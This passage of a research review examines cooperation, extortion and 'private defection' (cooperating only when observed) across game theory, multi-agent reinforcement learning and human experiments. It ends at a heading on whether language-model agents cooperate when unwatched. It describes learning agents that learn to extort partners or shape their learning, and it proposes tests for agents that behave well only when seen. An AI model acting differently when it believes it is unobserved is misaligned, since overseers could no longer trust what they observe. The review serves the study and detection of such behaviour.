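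Each extorter still earned more than its partners. The stronger one averaged 19.2 cents a round, while its partners averaged about 12.8. It would have made 37.3 cents from students who always cooperated. The generous programs made 23.5 and 23.7 cents, and overall they earned over 18 per cent more than the extorters. Students who cooperated 10 per cent less with the stronger extorter lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

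Hilbe and colleagues see this as punishment by people who want a fair outcome, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced them. Copying could be a simpler explanation. The students mostly copied the program's previous move, cooperating 81.1 per cent of the time after it had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student who merely copied would have got stuck in mutual defection without meaning to punish anyone. The generous programs opened by cooperating. Under either explanation, the students did not behave like naive learners, but this only partly protected them. Those who faced the stronger extorter earned less than half as much as those who faced the strongly generous program.

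Other experiments suggest that resistance to extortion depends on the circumstances. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people had longer to learn and knew that they were playing a computer, which gave them little reason to resist because a computer can't feel the loss. They ended up cooperating about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and by the end more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

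People can also extort each other. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports an experiment in which one player in each group had the power to replace another. Of 29 players with this power, 13 became extorters. They cooperated in 37.1 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59.2 per cent. The extorters averaged 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1, compared with 22.1 for the players who did not extort. The exploiter had the better alternatives in this experiment, the reverse of the situation that protects a learner.

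### Partners who do not adapt

Extorters can learn too. Chen and Fu looked for fixed strategies that make extortion unprofitable, and called them unbending. An extorter who demands a larger share from an unbending partner gets a lower score.

One example is a generous strategy that ties the scores together in the opposite way, so that its user always falls twice as far below the payoff for mutual cooperation as the other player does. When an extorter meets this strategy, both relations have to hold at once, and together they fix both scores. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula gives these results:

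| Extortion factor | Extorter's score against a full cooperator | Extorter's score against the unbending player | Unbending player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

An extorter gains by asking for more from a victim who adapts fully, but by asking for less from the unbending player. When paired with the unbending player, the extorter is the naive learner and will drift towards an equal split if it follows its own payoff.

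Standing firm lowers a player's score while the extorter holds out. At a factor of 3, the unbending player earns 1.40 a round instead of the 1.91 it could have by giving in. If the extorter never adjusts, that loss of about half a point a round is permanent, which is the same risk the learner took when it threatened to leave. Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt at different speeds, and found that unbending players who learned quickly could still bring about fairness and cooperation if they stayed partly unbending.

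The outcome also depends on the payoffs. In the usual game, one-sided cooperation gives the two players more in total than mutual defection (5 + 0 against 1 + 1). If it gives them less, an extorter can lose to its victim. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, a simple strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one outscores every extorter, and its lead grows as the extorter gets greedier.

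### Shaping what the other player learns

Press and Dyson's extorter follows a formula, but a program can also learn similar behaviour by taking into account how its actions will affect what the other player learns. This is called opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness).

A naive learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its own payoff given both players' present strategies. LOLA instead improves

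V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × slope of V₂ with respect to θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the step a naive opponent would take next, and η is the size of that step. The step depends on θ₁ because the opponent's best direction depends on how the LOLA player treats it. LOLA includes that dependence when it computes its own update.

The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows the effect. Suppose a player cooperates with probability x after the learner cooperates and y after the learner defects, and that x, y and the learner's rate of cooperation all start at 0.5. If the player is naive too, it takes the learner's behaviour as fixed, so as far as it can tell, raising x or y means giving more and getting nothing back. The slope of its payoff is −0.5 in both x and y, so with a step size of 0.1, both fall to 0.45.

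A LOLA player adds a term to its slopes to account for the learner's next step. The learner's slope is 3(x − y) − 1, so it rises by 3 for each unit increase in x and falls by 3 for each unit increase in y. Each unit increase in the learner's cooperation adds 3 to the LOLA player's payoff. At η = 0.1, the extra term is therefore 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.9 for x and −0.9 for y. The LOLA player's slopes become 0.4 and −1.4, so x rises to 0.54 and y falls to 0.36, which moves the player towards tit for tat even though it is only trying to increase its own payoff.

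The LOLA player may not stop at x = 1 and y = 0. If the learner always cooperates at that point, the slope for x is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so the LOLA player does better by defecting occasionally, as an extorter would.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. Adding 2 to every payoff turns it into a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and gives these average scores per round:

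| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Second-order LOLA | Naive | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Two naive learners playing each other learned to avoid exploitation by always defecting, and so earned almost nothing. When a naive learner played LOLA, it earned less than LOLA (−1.54 against −1.28 on the original scale) but far more than it would have with another naive learner. Two LOLA players nearly reached full cooperation, and their behaviour matched tit for tat in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 20.8 per cent for naive pairs. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, gained nothing by looking further ahead.

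Those scores come from players with exact access to each other's strategies. In a harder game, two players collect red and blue coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. Naive learners took coins of any colour. LOLA players took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they could read each other's strategies, but only about 60 per cent when they had to infer them from behaviour. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA only against opponents that improve by small steps, and expected that a wider search might find ways to exploit it.

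Later work fixed some of LOLA's faults. LOLA assumes that the other player is naive, which is false when two LOLA players meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without adapting itself. It tries to make the players' assumptions about each other consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, SOS, which mixes LOLA with a more stable rule to guarantee that learning settles down. Other methods use trial and error instead of predicting the opponent's next step. A slow learner plays through many of a fast learner's updates and discovers how to influence them, but someone has to decide in advance which player is slow and which is fast.

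### When learning happens within a game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed that division. Its agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of a game before each move. They can adapt to a partner during the game without changing their internal settings, as a language model adapts to what it has read in a conversation. Training changes those settings slowly, between games. A single agent can therefore be a fast naive learner within a game and a slow shaper across games.

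Each game lasted 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as the adjusted LOLA table. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple player with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. The researchers repeated the training with ten random starting points and two training methods. In the first, a standard method, the agent learned directly from its payoffs. In the second, it learned to predict the course of the game, simulated 15 rounds ahead, and favoured moves that led to higher predicted payoffs.

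Both methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other. Neither method had a built-in assumption about how the other agent learned, so Weis and colleagues analyzed the process to find out why the agents cooperated.

First, they trained an agent only against the random players. It learned to identify its type of partner during a game and switch to the best reply. Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, playing so that the frozen agent's best reply was to cooperate on unfair terms. The new agent earned about 0.9 points a round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with the standard method. At b = 2 and c = 1, a partner with no better option will keep cooperating even if the exploiter defects in up to half of all rounds, so an exploiter could earn at most 1.5 points a round.

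Then they paired two of the extorters. Each tried to push the other into cooperating, and because each still adapted during the game, both partly gave in. Training reinforced the change, and both became more cooperative from one game to the next. Agents in the mixed training developed similarly. Early in training, they began each game by trying to extort the other agent, and cooperation rose as the game went on.

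Removing either part of the set-up led to mutual defection. Agents that trained only against other learning agents never had to work out whom they were facing. Agents that received a description of their partner at the start of each game no longer needed to adapt during play, so their partner could not shape their behaviour. Adapting to a partner during play let an extorter exploit the frozen agent, but it also made cooperation between two learners possible.

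The result is less reliable with the standard training method. Pairs of extorters trained with it moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The agents that did cooperate did so only conditionally, and mostly defected against random players who did not reciprocate.

Weis and colleagues suggest that larger models could come to cooperate in the same way, because they also adapt to their input and train on varied behaviour. Their evidence comes from small networks playing a single game in which both players saw every move. An agent facing a private defector would have to shape the defector's behaviour without seeing all of its moves.

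## Can groups of learning agents reach cooperation with few observers?

A learner that sees little of how a partner treats it can also watch how that partner treats others, and use this to choose partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that selfish Q-learners come to play tit for tat if they can choose their partners, but always defect if they meet at random. But those agents knew the last move of every possible partner. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, removed most of that information.

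### One observer per game

In the main experiments, 30 Q-learning agents played a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. An agent that exploited a cooperator got 4 and its victim got 0. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point per game for each player. In every round, each agent picked a partner, who could not refuse. Both then chose a move based on the last move they remembered the other making, and a memory lasted until a newer one replaced it.

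At first the agents remembered only what others had done to them. After about 5,000 episodes of several rounds each, the most common outcome became exploitation, where one player cooperates and the other defects. In the earlier design, only the agent that picked its partner learned from the game whom to pick in future. When Leung and colleagues let both players learn this, mutual cooperation rose from under 20 to over 40 per cent, but it rose no further while agents relied on direct experience alone.

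They then added one randomly chosen observer to each game, who remembered what both players did. On average, an agent plays two games per round, one with a partner it picked and one with an agent that picked it, and observes one more. Observing doubles the number of moves an agent learns about from two per round to four, but only two of the other 29 agents learn about any single move. Even so, mutual cooperation passed 90 per cent after about 17,000 episodes, averaged over 20 simulations.

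An agent could play one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, or the reverse of tit for tat. The mix of strategies changed in four phases.

| Episodes | Outcomes of games | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | exploitation most common, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection | all four about equally common |
| 1,000 to 12,500 | mutual defection falls; exploitation and mutual cooperation about equal | slightly fewer unconditional cooperators |
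| 12,500 to 17,000 | mutual cooperation rises sharply | tit for tat spreads |
| 17,000 onwards | over 90 per cent mutual cooperation | mostly tit for tat, then unconditional cooperation |

In the second phase the agents had learned to recognise cooperators, which helped tit-for-tat players find good partners but also defectors find victims. As tit for tat spread, defectors more often picked partners who knew their record and defected in return. Defectors then got 1 point instead of 4 and gradually learned to cooperate.

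Observation also made agents less dependent on partners they already knew. They picked 4.26 different partners per episode on average, compared with 1.5 when they had only their own experience. Agents that stayed with one familiar partner did badly when that partner changed its strategy.

These agents' memories record selfish and justified defections the same way. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, honest cooperators cannot survive under a norm that treats the two alike. Choosing partners probably reduces the harm here, because a tit-for-tat player that can pick cooperators has fewer occasions to punish.

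Cooperation fell to about 85 per cent in a population of 50, and adding a second observer per game brought it back above 90. These results fit the change in the share of bystanders who observe each game. With one observer, that share is one in 28 for 30 agents and one in 48 for 50 agents. A second observer raises it to one in 24 for 50 agents.

Cooperation also depended on how fast agents learned. Agents normally made a random choice 1 per cent of the time, and cooperation started to grow after 12,500 episodes. When they chose at random 0.5 per cent of the time, it started to grow only after 25,000. At 5 per cent, it grew sooner but stayed below 80 per cent. Random moves alone do not explain that ceiling, because two players who each chose at random 5 per cent of the time and otherwise cooperated would both cooperate in 95 per cent of games. Leung and colleagues found that more agents became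 unconditional cooperators, which left the group less able to resist defectors. Raising or lowering the learning rate had similar effects.

This experiment tests scarce observation, not private defection. Every game has an observer, but the players have no information about who it is when they choose their moves, so an agent cannot learn to cooperate when observed and defect when not. As in Kim and Murase's model, other agents miss games at random, so a defector cannot target the games they miss.

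### Why choosing partners helps

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives mathematically when partner choice makes learners more cooperative. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts by gradient ascent. The agents follow an imposed rule for changing partners instead of learning one. Under the best-known rule, out for tat, two players stay together only if both cooperated.

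Suppose an agent plays two rounds. Cooperating in the first lets it keep a partner who also cooperated, and partners who cooperate once are more likely than average to do so again. Compared with drawing a new partner at random, this raises the next partner's expected rate of cooperation by V, the variance of cooperation rates across the population. The agent gives up c in each round it cooperates, so learning favours cooperation only if

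bV > 2c.

If everyone cooperates equally often, V is zero and a new partner is as good as the old one, so agents have no incentive to cooperate. V is at most 1/4, when half the population always cooperates and half always defects, so the benefit b must be more than eight times c. The paper's figure of four times is too low by its own formula. The required ratio is lower in longer episodes, because a good partnership can last for more rounds.

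The opposite rule, which keeps two players together only if both defected, works equally well over two rounds, because a defector risks getting stuck with another defector. If pairs always stay together or always separate, all the agents end up defecting. Under out for tat, cooperation can grow but does not become universal. As the agents become more alike, V shrinks until learning no longer favours cooperation.

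Hidden defections weaken this incentive. If a partner notices the agent's defection only with probability q, the agent can often defect without losing a good partner. Cooperation then requires qbV > 2c, provided the agent still notices its partner's defections.

### Learning whom to praise and blame

The agents in these studies learn how to act on a record, but agents can also learn what should count as a good record. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025), agents on a grid assign reputations to their neighbours. Defection earns higher rewards at first, but cooperation overtakes it as agents learn to give low reputations to those who behave badly.

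Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, give this task to a central learner instead. The population has 100 players, who can always cooperate, always defect, or help only recipients in good standing. Players update their strategies one at a time, copying others who earn more or occasionally switching at random. Before each update, the central learner sees a sample of interactions and selects one of 16 norms for judging donors. Its reward is the population's rate of cooperation. In the experiments, b was ten times c, players who meant to help failed 1 per cent of the time, and observers misjudged 1 per cent of acts.

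The sample contains actions but not strategies. For example, a player who refuses to cooperate with someone in bad standing could be an open defector or a discriminating cooperator. When the central learner saw only one interaction per step, it did about as well as a learner that chose norms at random. Seeing 10, 100 or 1,000 interactions usually helped, but not always, because a better-informed learner also has more distinctions to learn. Populations of mostly unconditional cooperators and defectors drifted to defection no matter how many interactions the learner saw. Few players in these populations act on reputations, so changing the norm has little effect.

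Even with many observations, the learner got less cooperation than a system that kept one good norm throughout, whether that norm was stern judging or scoring, which approves of all help and condemns every refusal. These results are preliminary, and they concern a poorly informed judge rather than players who act in private, since everyone in the population sees every interaction. Still, the results suggest that a group with few observations may do better to keep a norm that already works than to try to learn the ideal one.

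### Inferring what a partner values

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that asks why a partner acted as it did. Their Bayesian Reciprocator adds other players' payoffs to its own, but weights each by its belief that the other player values people in the same way. If B is that belief, it helps when

B × b > c.

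With b = 3 and c = 1, a Reciprocator helps another agent if it estimates the chance that the agent is also a Reciprocator to be slightly above one-third or higher. Its initial estimate is 50 per cent, so it begins by helping.

After each action, the Reciprocator updates its beliefs by comparing how likely each type of player was to act that way. Suppose the other types are a selfish player, which never helps at a loss, and an altruist, which always helps. The Reciprocator assigns each a probability of 25 per cent, and one move in five goes wrong by accident. If a new partner refuses to help, B falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent, and the Reciprocator stops helping. But if B had already reached 90 per cent, with the rest split equally, the same refusal would lower it only to 78 per cent. The Reciprocator would then treat the refusal as a probable accident and keep helping.

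It also considers what its partner knew. If Alice refuses Bob after he has refused her, she may be a Reciprocator responding to his behaviour. Bob interprets her choice by estimating her beliefs from the events they both saw. This lets him distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones, which the agents with one observer per game could not do.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested the Reciprocator against selfish players and altruists in populations of ten, where successful types spread. The costs, benefits and available actions changed in every interaction. When only the players involved saw each action and 2.5 per cent of actions went wrong, Reciprocators became the most common type if pairs interacted at least three times. In nine-round games, they outcompeted selfish players at any error rate below 30 per cent.

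In another test, no pair met twice, and each interaction had some chance of being visible to the whole population. Selfish players won when that chance was low, and Reciprocators when it was high. With full visibility, Reciprocators could withstand accidental actions at rates above 20 per cent, but lost once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of actions. Misperception is more harmful because players form different beliefs while each assumes that everyone saw the same thing.

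The Reciprocator also did well in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma against unconditional players, tit for tat, a more generous tit for tat, an extorter, and two other strategies that respond to the last round. The simpler cooperative strategies broke down once the error rate exceeded 10 per cent, while the Reciprocator tolerated error rates two to three times as high. It also sustained cooperation in shorter games and with smaller benefits.

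None of the Reciprocator's competitors behaved differently depending on who was watching. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player cannot fake the Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but a private defector needs to adopt it only in public. Suppose an observer starts out 50 per cent confident that a player is a Reciprocator, and gives a 25 per cent chance each to a private defector and a selfish player. Public help can rule out the selfish player, but the other two act identically in public. The observer's confidence that the player is a Reciprocator can therefore rise to two-thirds but no further, however much public help the observer sees. At b = 3 and c = 1, that is enough for the observer to keep helping a private defector.

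### Help that nobody sees

Private cooperation can also be hard to learn when nobody has a reason to defect. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) uses a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent gets a reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open, so the first agent must drop the key after using it. Leaving the key for the other agent is a hidden gift because each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other has already used it.

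Agents trained with each of the nine learning methods tested, including several designed for teams, won the joint reward less often than agents that moved at random. With several of the methods, the agents almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Agents using a simple form of gradient ascent learned to share the key once each agent was told its own previous action, though their success varied widely. The more elaborate methods still failed with this information. The agents also had a memory for past inputs, so they could now connect the joint reward with having dropped the key earlier.

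Malenfant and Richards then added a correction inspired by LOLA, the opponent-shaping method. In its most successful form, an agent uses only its own strategy to correct for changes in how likely the joint reward is. This made learning steadier than either version of LOLA they tried, but the agent must know which part of its reward is shared.

This task is not a social dilemma, because an agent loses nothing by leaving the key, but it is still relevant to private defection. An agent that stops helping in private may have learned that it can do so without consequences, or it may never have learned that helping benefits it. Recording only how often agents help would not distinguish these explanations.

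### What a direct test would need

The one-observer experiment could include private defectors with few changes. Only some games would have an observer, and each agent would get a signal showing whether its game had one. Agents could then learn counterparts of all sixteen rules in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, using the partner's last remembered move in place of its reputation.

The experimenters would also have to control how often private acts become known. They could then test Ohtsuki and colleagues' condition, which implies that, with b = 3 and c = 1, honest cooperation should be able to last if others see more than 11 per cent of private rounds when a quarter of all rounds are public, and more than 29 per cent when 80 per cent are public. Learners that remember their partners might need less observation by bystanders, because a victim can retaliate or go elsewhere. To measure the effect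 of reputation alone, the experimenters would have to prevent victims in some runs from recognising the partner who cheated them.

Starting conditions also matter because honesty and private defection can both be stable. Some groups should start with mostly honest agents and others with mostly private defectors. In each group, the experimenters would compare the two types' payoffs and check which type spreads as the agents keep learning. A high overall rate of cooperation would not show which type had spread, because private defectors also cooperate in public.

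Two further checks would help explain the result. After training, the experimenters could give agents a false signal that a public game was private. Private defectors should then defect, while honest cooperators should keep cooperating. The experimenters could also train a comparison group whose signal was random. If those agents also failed to cooperate, the cause could be the difficulty of learning from delayed rewards rather than the opportunity to cheat unseen.

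No published experiment appears to combine these features. The nearest is a study of Clean Up, a game in which a group must provide a public good. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) report that human groups cooperated when members could identify one another and track reputations, but failed when everyone was anonymous. Groups of learning agents showed the same difference, and both people and agents succeeded by taking turns.

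That comparison shows learners can respond to whether others can identify them. But the researchers gave the agents an intrinsic motivation to seek a good reputation, so they did not have to learn its value from the game's payoffs. And anonymity applied to whole groups, so the comparison does not show whether an agent that was honest in private would have earned more than a groupmate that cooperated only when seen.

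## What do people do when they think nobody can see them?

Experimenters have compared the earnings of people who cooperate only when seen with those of people who also cooperate when unseen. In *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009), Engelmann and Fischbacher had 80 students in Zurich play 80 periods of a donation game, in five sessions of 16 students. In each period, a computer paired the students at random and made one of each pair the donor, who could give up 6 points to give the recipient 15. Ten points were worth one Swiss franc.

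Each student's score counted how often they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Future donors could see public scores but not private ones, so a student with a private score could refuse to help without losing anything later. Half of the students had public scores for the first 40 periods and private ones for the last 40, and the other half had the reverse. Everyone knew about the switch from the start. The table shows how often donors helped.

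| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score private |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's score public | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's score private | 37% | 32% |

Donors with public scores helped 37 percentage points more often, whether or not they could see the recipient's score. About half of the help given in public was therefore strategic, and donors would probably have given the rest anyway.

In the bottom right cell, donors knew nothing about the recipient and nobody would learn what they did, yet they helped 32 per cent of the time. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest the motive was altruism or a wish to raise the total payoff. Some of the help may have been error, since many of Duffy and colleagues' subjects cooperated at a loss even with a robot whose rule they knew. But, much like an honest cooperator, donors with private scores helped recipients with high scores more often and never helped those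 who had helped only once in five turns.

### Who earned more

Students managed their public scores fairly precisely. The most common private score was 0 out of 5, while the most common public score was 4. Keeping a public score of 4 also earned the most, about 2.4 points a period, compared with 1.9 for a 5 and 1.4 for a 3. Recipients with a 5 got help only slightly more often than those with a 4 (about 66 per cent of the time against 64, judging by these returns), which was too little to make up for the extra giving. Students with public scores helped more often after falling below 4 and less often after rising above it.

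Because every student played under both conditions, the experiment also shows which individuals defected in private. Twenty of the 80 never helped while their score was private but helped several times while it was public. Luck can explain few of these cases, because each student made about 20 choices with a private score, and someone inclined to help one time in five would refuse all 20 only about 1 per cent of the time. Another 23 students helped at least twice as often in public as in private. Only 16 showed no general tendency to help more in public.

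Of the 20 who never helped in private, eight clearly favoured recipients with good scores when they helped in public, as the private defector in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model does. The other 12 seem to have helped only to keep up their own scores. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein predicted in 2001 that such players could invade a population of donors who look only at the recipient's record.

The payoffs support that prediction. Students who helped at least twice as often in public as in private, and paid little attention to recipients' scores, earned 1.23 times their session's average. Those who paid attention to recipients' scores and changed their own behaviour less between public and private earned 0.69 times the average. Much of the difference comes from the private periods, where never helping saved a student 12 francs (120 points) compared with always helping. The average student earned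 only about 19 francs from the whole game.

Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that the first group would drive out the others in an evolving population. But the design greatly favoured private defectors, because they knew exactly when their scores were private, and donors treated recipients with private scores nearly as well as the rest. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, honesty also cannot last under such complete privacy. Public scores also penalised students who refused to help a selfish recipient, because later donors could not tell why they had refused.

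### What people pay to hide

Privacy was free in Zurich, but people will also pay for it. In *To qualify as a social partner, humans hide severe punishment*, Rockenbach and Milinski (2011) had groups of five play two blocks of 15 rounds. Four members decided how many points to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally among the four. Each point a player put in therefore earned every one of them, including that player, half a point.

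The fifth member watched the other four play and replaced one of them after 15 rounds. The observer could remove a player at random, or pay to choose which one. This gave players a reason to look generous, and the observer a reason to find out who was not generous. Players could pay to hide a decision from the observer, and the observer could pay to hide which players they were watching.

Players paid to hide low contributions and left high ones in view. Observers preferred high contributors as future partners. But an observer was not enough to sustain cooperation. According to the Max Planck Society's *Punishment of egoistic behaviour is not rewarded*, selfish play took over within a few rounds when players could only contribute or refuse. Generosity could succeed in two other versions of the game, one where players could give up points to punish each other after each round, and one where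 they could also make gifts to one another after seeing what the recipient had given and received.

Players also paid to hide severe punishment of others, even though observers ignored punishment when choosing partners. Rockenbach and Milinski find this puzzling. Players may have expected observers to see only the harm and not what had provoked it. Nakamura and Masuda's donors face the same difficulty when they refuse to help someone in bad standing.

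If observers can tell when a player has hidden a decision, and only low contributors pay to hide theirs, observers can treat every hidden decision as a low contribution. Hiding then protects a player only if generous players sometimes do it too, or if observers fail to draw the inference.

In the introduction to their study, reproduced in Bownds's *How to qualify as a social partner* (2011), Rockenbach and Milinski argue that people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching, so an observer learns more by watching in secret. The person being watched should look for faint signs of an observer but not show that they have noticed any, because their good behaviour stops being good evidence once the observer realises they have noticed. Milinski compares the result to an arms race.

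Secret watching can help an observer even in rounds it does not watch, because players who know that observers may be hidden have less reason to think they are unobserved when they see no observer.

### Lying about what you gave

Someone who cannot hide an act may be able to misreport it. *Misrepresentation of group contributions undermines conditional cooperation in a human decision making experiment* (Van den Berg, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports on 870 people in China and the United States who played online in fixed groups of five for ten rounds. Each player received 5 points a round and chose how many to contribute to a group project. The experimenters multiplied the total by an undisclosed number between 1.5 and 2.5 and shared the result equally.

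In some groups, players saw what each member had actually contributed. In the others, each player entered a real contribution and a stated one, which could be false without penalty, and the rest of the group saw only the stated one.

Of the players who could misreport, 77 per cent did so at least once, 60 per cent in at least half of the rounds, and 19 per cent every time. These figures include people who claimed to have given less than they did. About 68 per cent of Chinese players and 58 per cent of Americans exaggerated more often than they understated. The typical exaggeration was a little over a third of the 5 points. The most extreme lie, giving nothing and claiming to have given everything, made up 10.9 per cent of American reports and 4.3 per cent of Chinese ones.

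The option to lie made people respond less strongly to one another. When contributions were visible, a player gave 0.60 points more for each additional point that the others had given on average in the previous round, compared with 0.27 points more when players saw only statements.

Contributing is worthwhile partly because the other players respond by contributing more. If the multiplier is 2, each point in the project returns 0.4 points to each of the five members, so a player who contributes an extra point immediately loses 0.6 points. If the other four then raise their contributions by a total of 0.60 points, the player gets back 0.24 points in the next round. When players report their own contributions and nobody verifies them, the return is only about 0.11 points, and a player can get it by falsely claiming to have contributed the extra point.

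Players also gave less after rounds in which the others had lied more, even though they never saw the real contributions. Van den Berg and colleagues suggest that people distrusted high claims. But some players may have worked out that others were lying, because everyone saw the size of the project after multiplication. If players claim to have given 20 points in total but give 14, and the multiplier is 2, the project comes to 28 points instead of the 40 it would have reached if the claims were true.

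Lying did less to reduce how much people gave. American players contributed about as much whether or not they could lie. Chinese players contributed significantly less when they could lie, but only in groups that saw each member's actual or claimed contribution rather than just the total. Van den Berg and colleagues think the Chinese players cared more about building a reputation and so were quicker to suspect others of faking one. In both cases, cooperation survived ten rounds of free concealment, whereas in McNally and Jackson's evolutionary model it collapses when concealment costs almost nothing. Ten rounds may be too few for people to abandon cooperation as a population can over many generations.

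### Names and neighbours

An observer may see everything a player does without knowing who the player is. *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2017) compared 80 students in Kunming who played anonymously with 74 who saw each other's names. Each pair played a repeated game with a 75 per cent chance of another round. A player could cooperate, which lost them 1 point and gave their partner 2; defect, which gained them 1 point and took 1 from their partner; or punish, which lost them 1 point and took 4 from their partner.

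Players cooperated more and defected less when they knew who their partner was. The median payoff rose from −0.32 points a round in anonymous play to 0.40 with names, compared with 1 point for two players who always cooperate. Players who defected more often earned more in anonymous play, but the more cooperative players earned more when names were known. Frequent punishers earned less in both conditions.

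A player who cooperates rather than defects gives up 2 points, and the partner gains 3. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, a player whose partner plays grim should cooperate if the partner notices more than two-thirds of defections. Partners saw every move even in anonymous play, so they could have sustained cooperation, but they mostly did not.

Names probably mattered because the named players were classmates. They already knew something about each other and would meet again after the experiment, when a defection in the laboratory might still count against them. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of being named, knowing the other players and expecting to meet them again. Wang and colleagues suggest testing how much of the effect remains when strangers merely introduce themselves.

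Erez Yoeli and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of visibility outside the laboratory. They worked with a utility company that was recruiting people for a programme to prevent blackouts, and varied whether others could see who had signed up. In the version of their study in the National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2014), which covers 2,413 people, visibility tripled participation and had nearly seven times the effect of offering $25.

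If visibility put nobody off, two out of three people who signed up in public would not have done so in private. In Zurich, the share was about half. A tripling in sign-ups does not by itself give the share of private defectors in the population. If sign-ups rose from 10 to 30 per cent, a fifth of the population would help only when others can see, but if they rose from 1 to 3 per cent, one person in 50 would. Neither figure includes people who never sign up.

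### Pictures of eyes

Some psychologists have proposed that people respond even to a picture of an observer. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts (2006) put a notice above an honesty box in a university coffee room and alternated its picture each week between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. The test was small, covering one room over ten weeks.

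Later work has not supported a general effect on generosity. In two meta-analyses, Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) found that images of eyes increased neither how much people gave nor how likely they were to give anything. The images may, however, deter petty misconduct. Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox (2019) pooled studies of behaviour such as littering and theft, and estimated that eyes reduced it by about a third.

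A picture of eyes does not make discovery more likely, so a private defector who judges the situation correctly should ignore the picture. If people were strongly inclined to assume that someone is watching, as in the error-management account, we might expect such pictures to have a larger and more consistent effect than they do. Raihani and Bshary cite evidence that people distinguish real situations fairly well, giving more when others can see their contributions and cooperating less when a relationship is about to end.

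### How many people are private defectors?

The Zurich experiment gives the most direct estimate because it followed the same people in public and in private. A quarter of the students cooperated only when others could see them. The share rises to 54 per cent if it includes everyone who helped at least twice as often in public, but many of that larger group also helped in private. Most people fall somewhere between the models' honest cooperator and private defector. The misreporting experiment also suggests this, since most players exaggerated how much they gave but seldom claimed to have given everything after giving nothing.

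These shares also depend on how sure people are of their privacy. The Zurich students knew that no other participant would ever see their private scores. People seldom have that guarantee outside a laboratory, and some of the students who refused to help might have helped if there had been a small chance of discovery.

But the experimenters could see every choice, and the students knew it. Engelmann and Fischbacher acknowledge that some students may have helped in private to look good to the researchers, and that switching between public and private scores could have made them more conscious of how they looked. They cite an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1996) in which people dividing money between themselves and a stranger gave significantly less when the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice.

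A quarter may therefore be too low an estimate for people who are sure that nobody can see them. The difference may be large. In List's study of sports-card dealers, local dealers broke most of their uncheckable promises on the show floor but none in the room where they knew he was studying them.

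## Do language-model agents cooperate when they believe nobody is watching?

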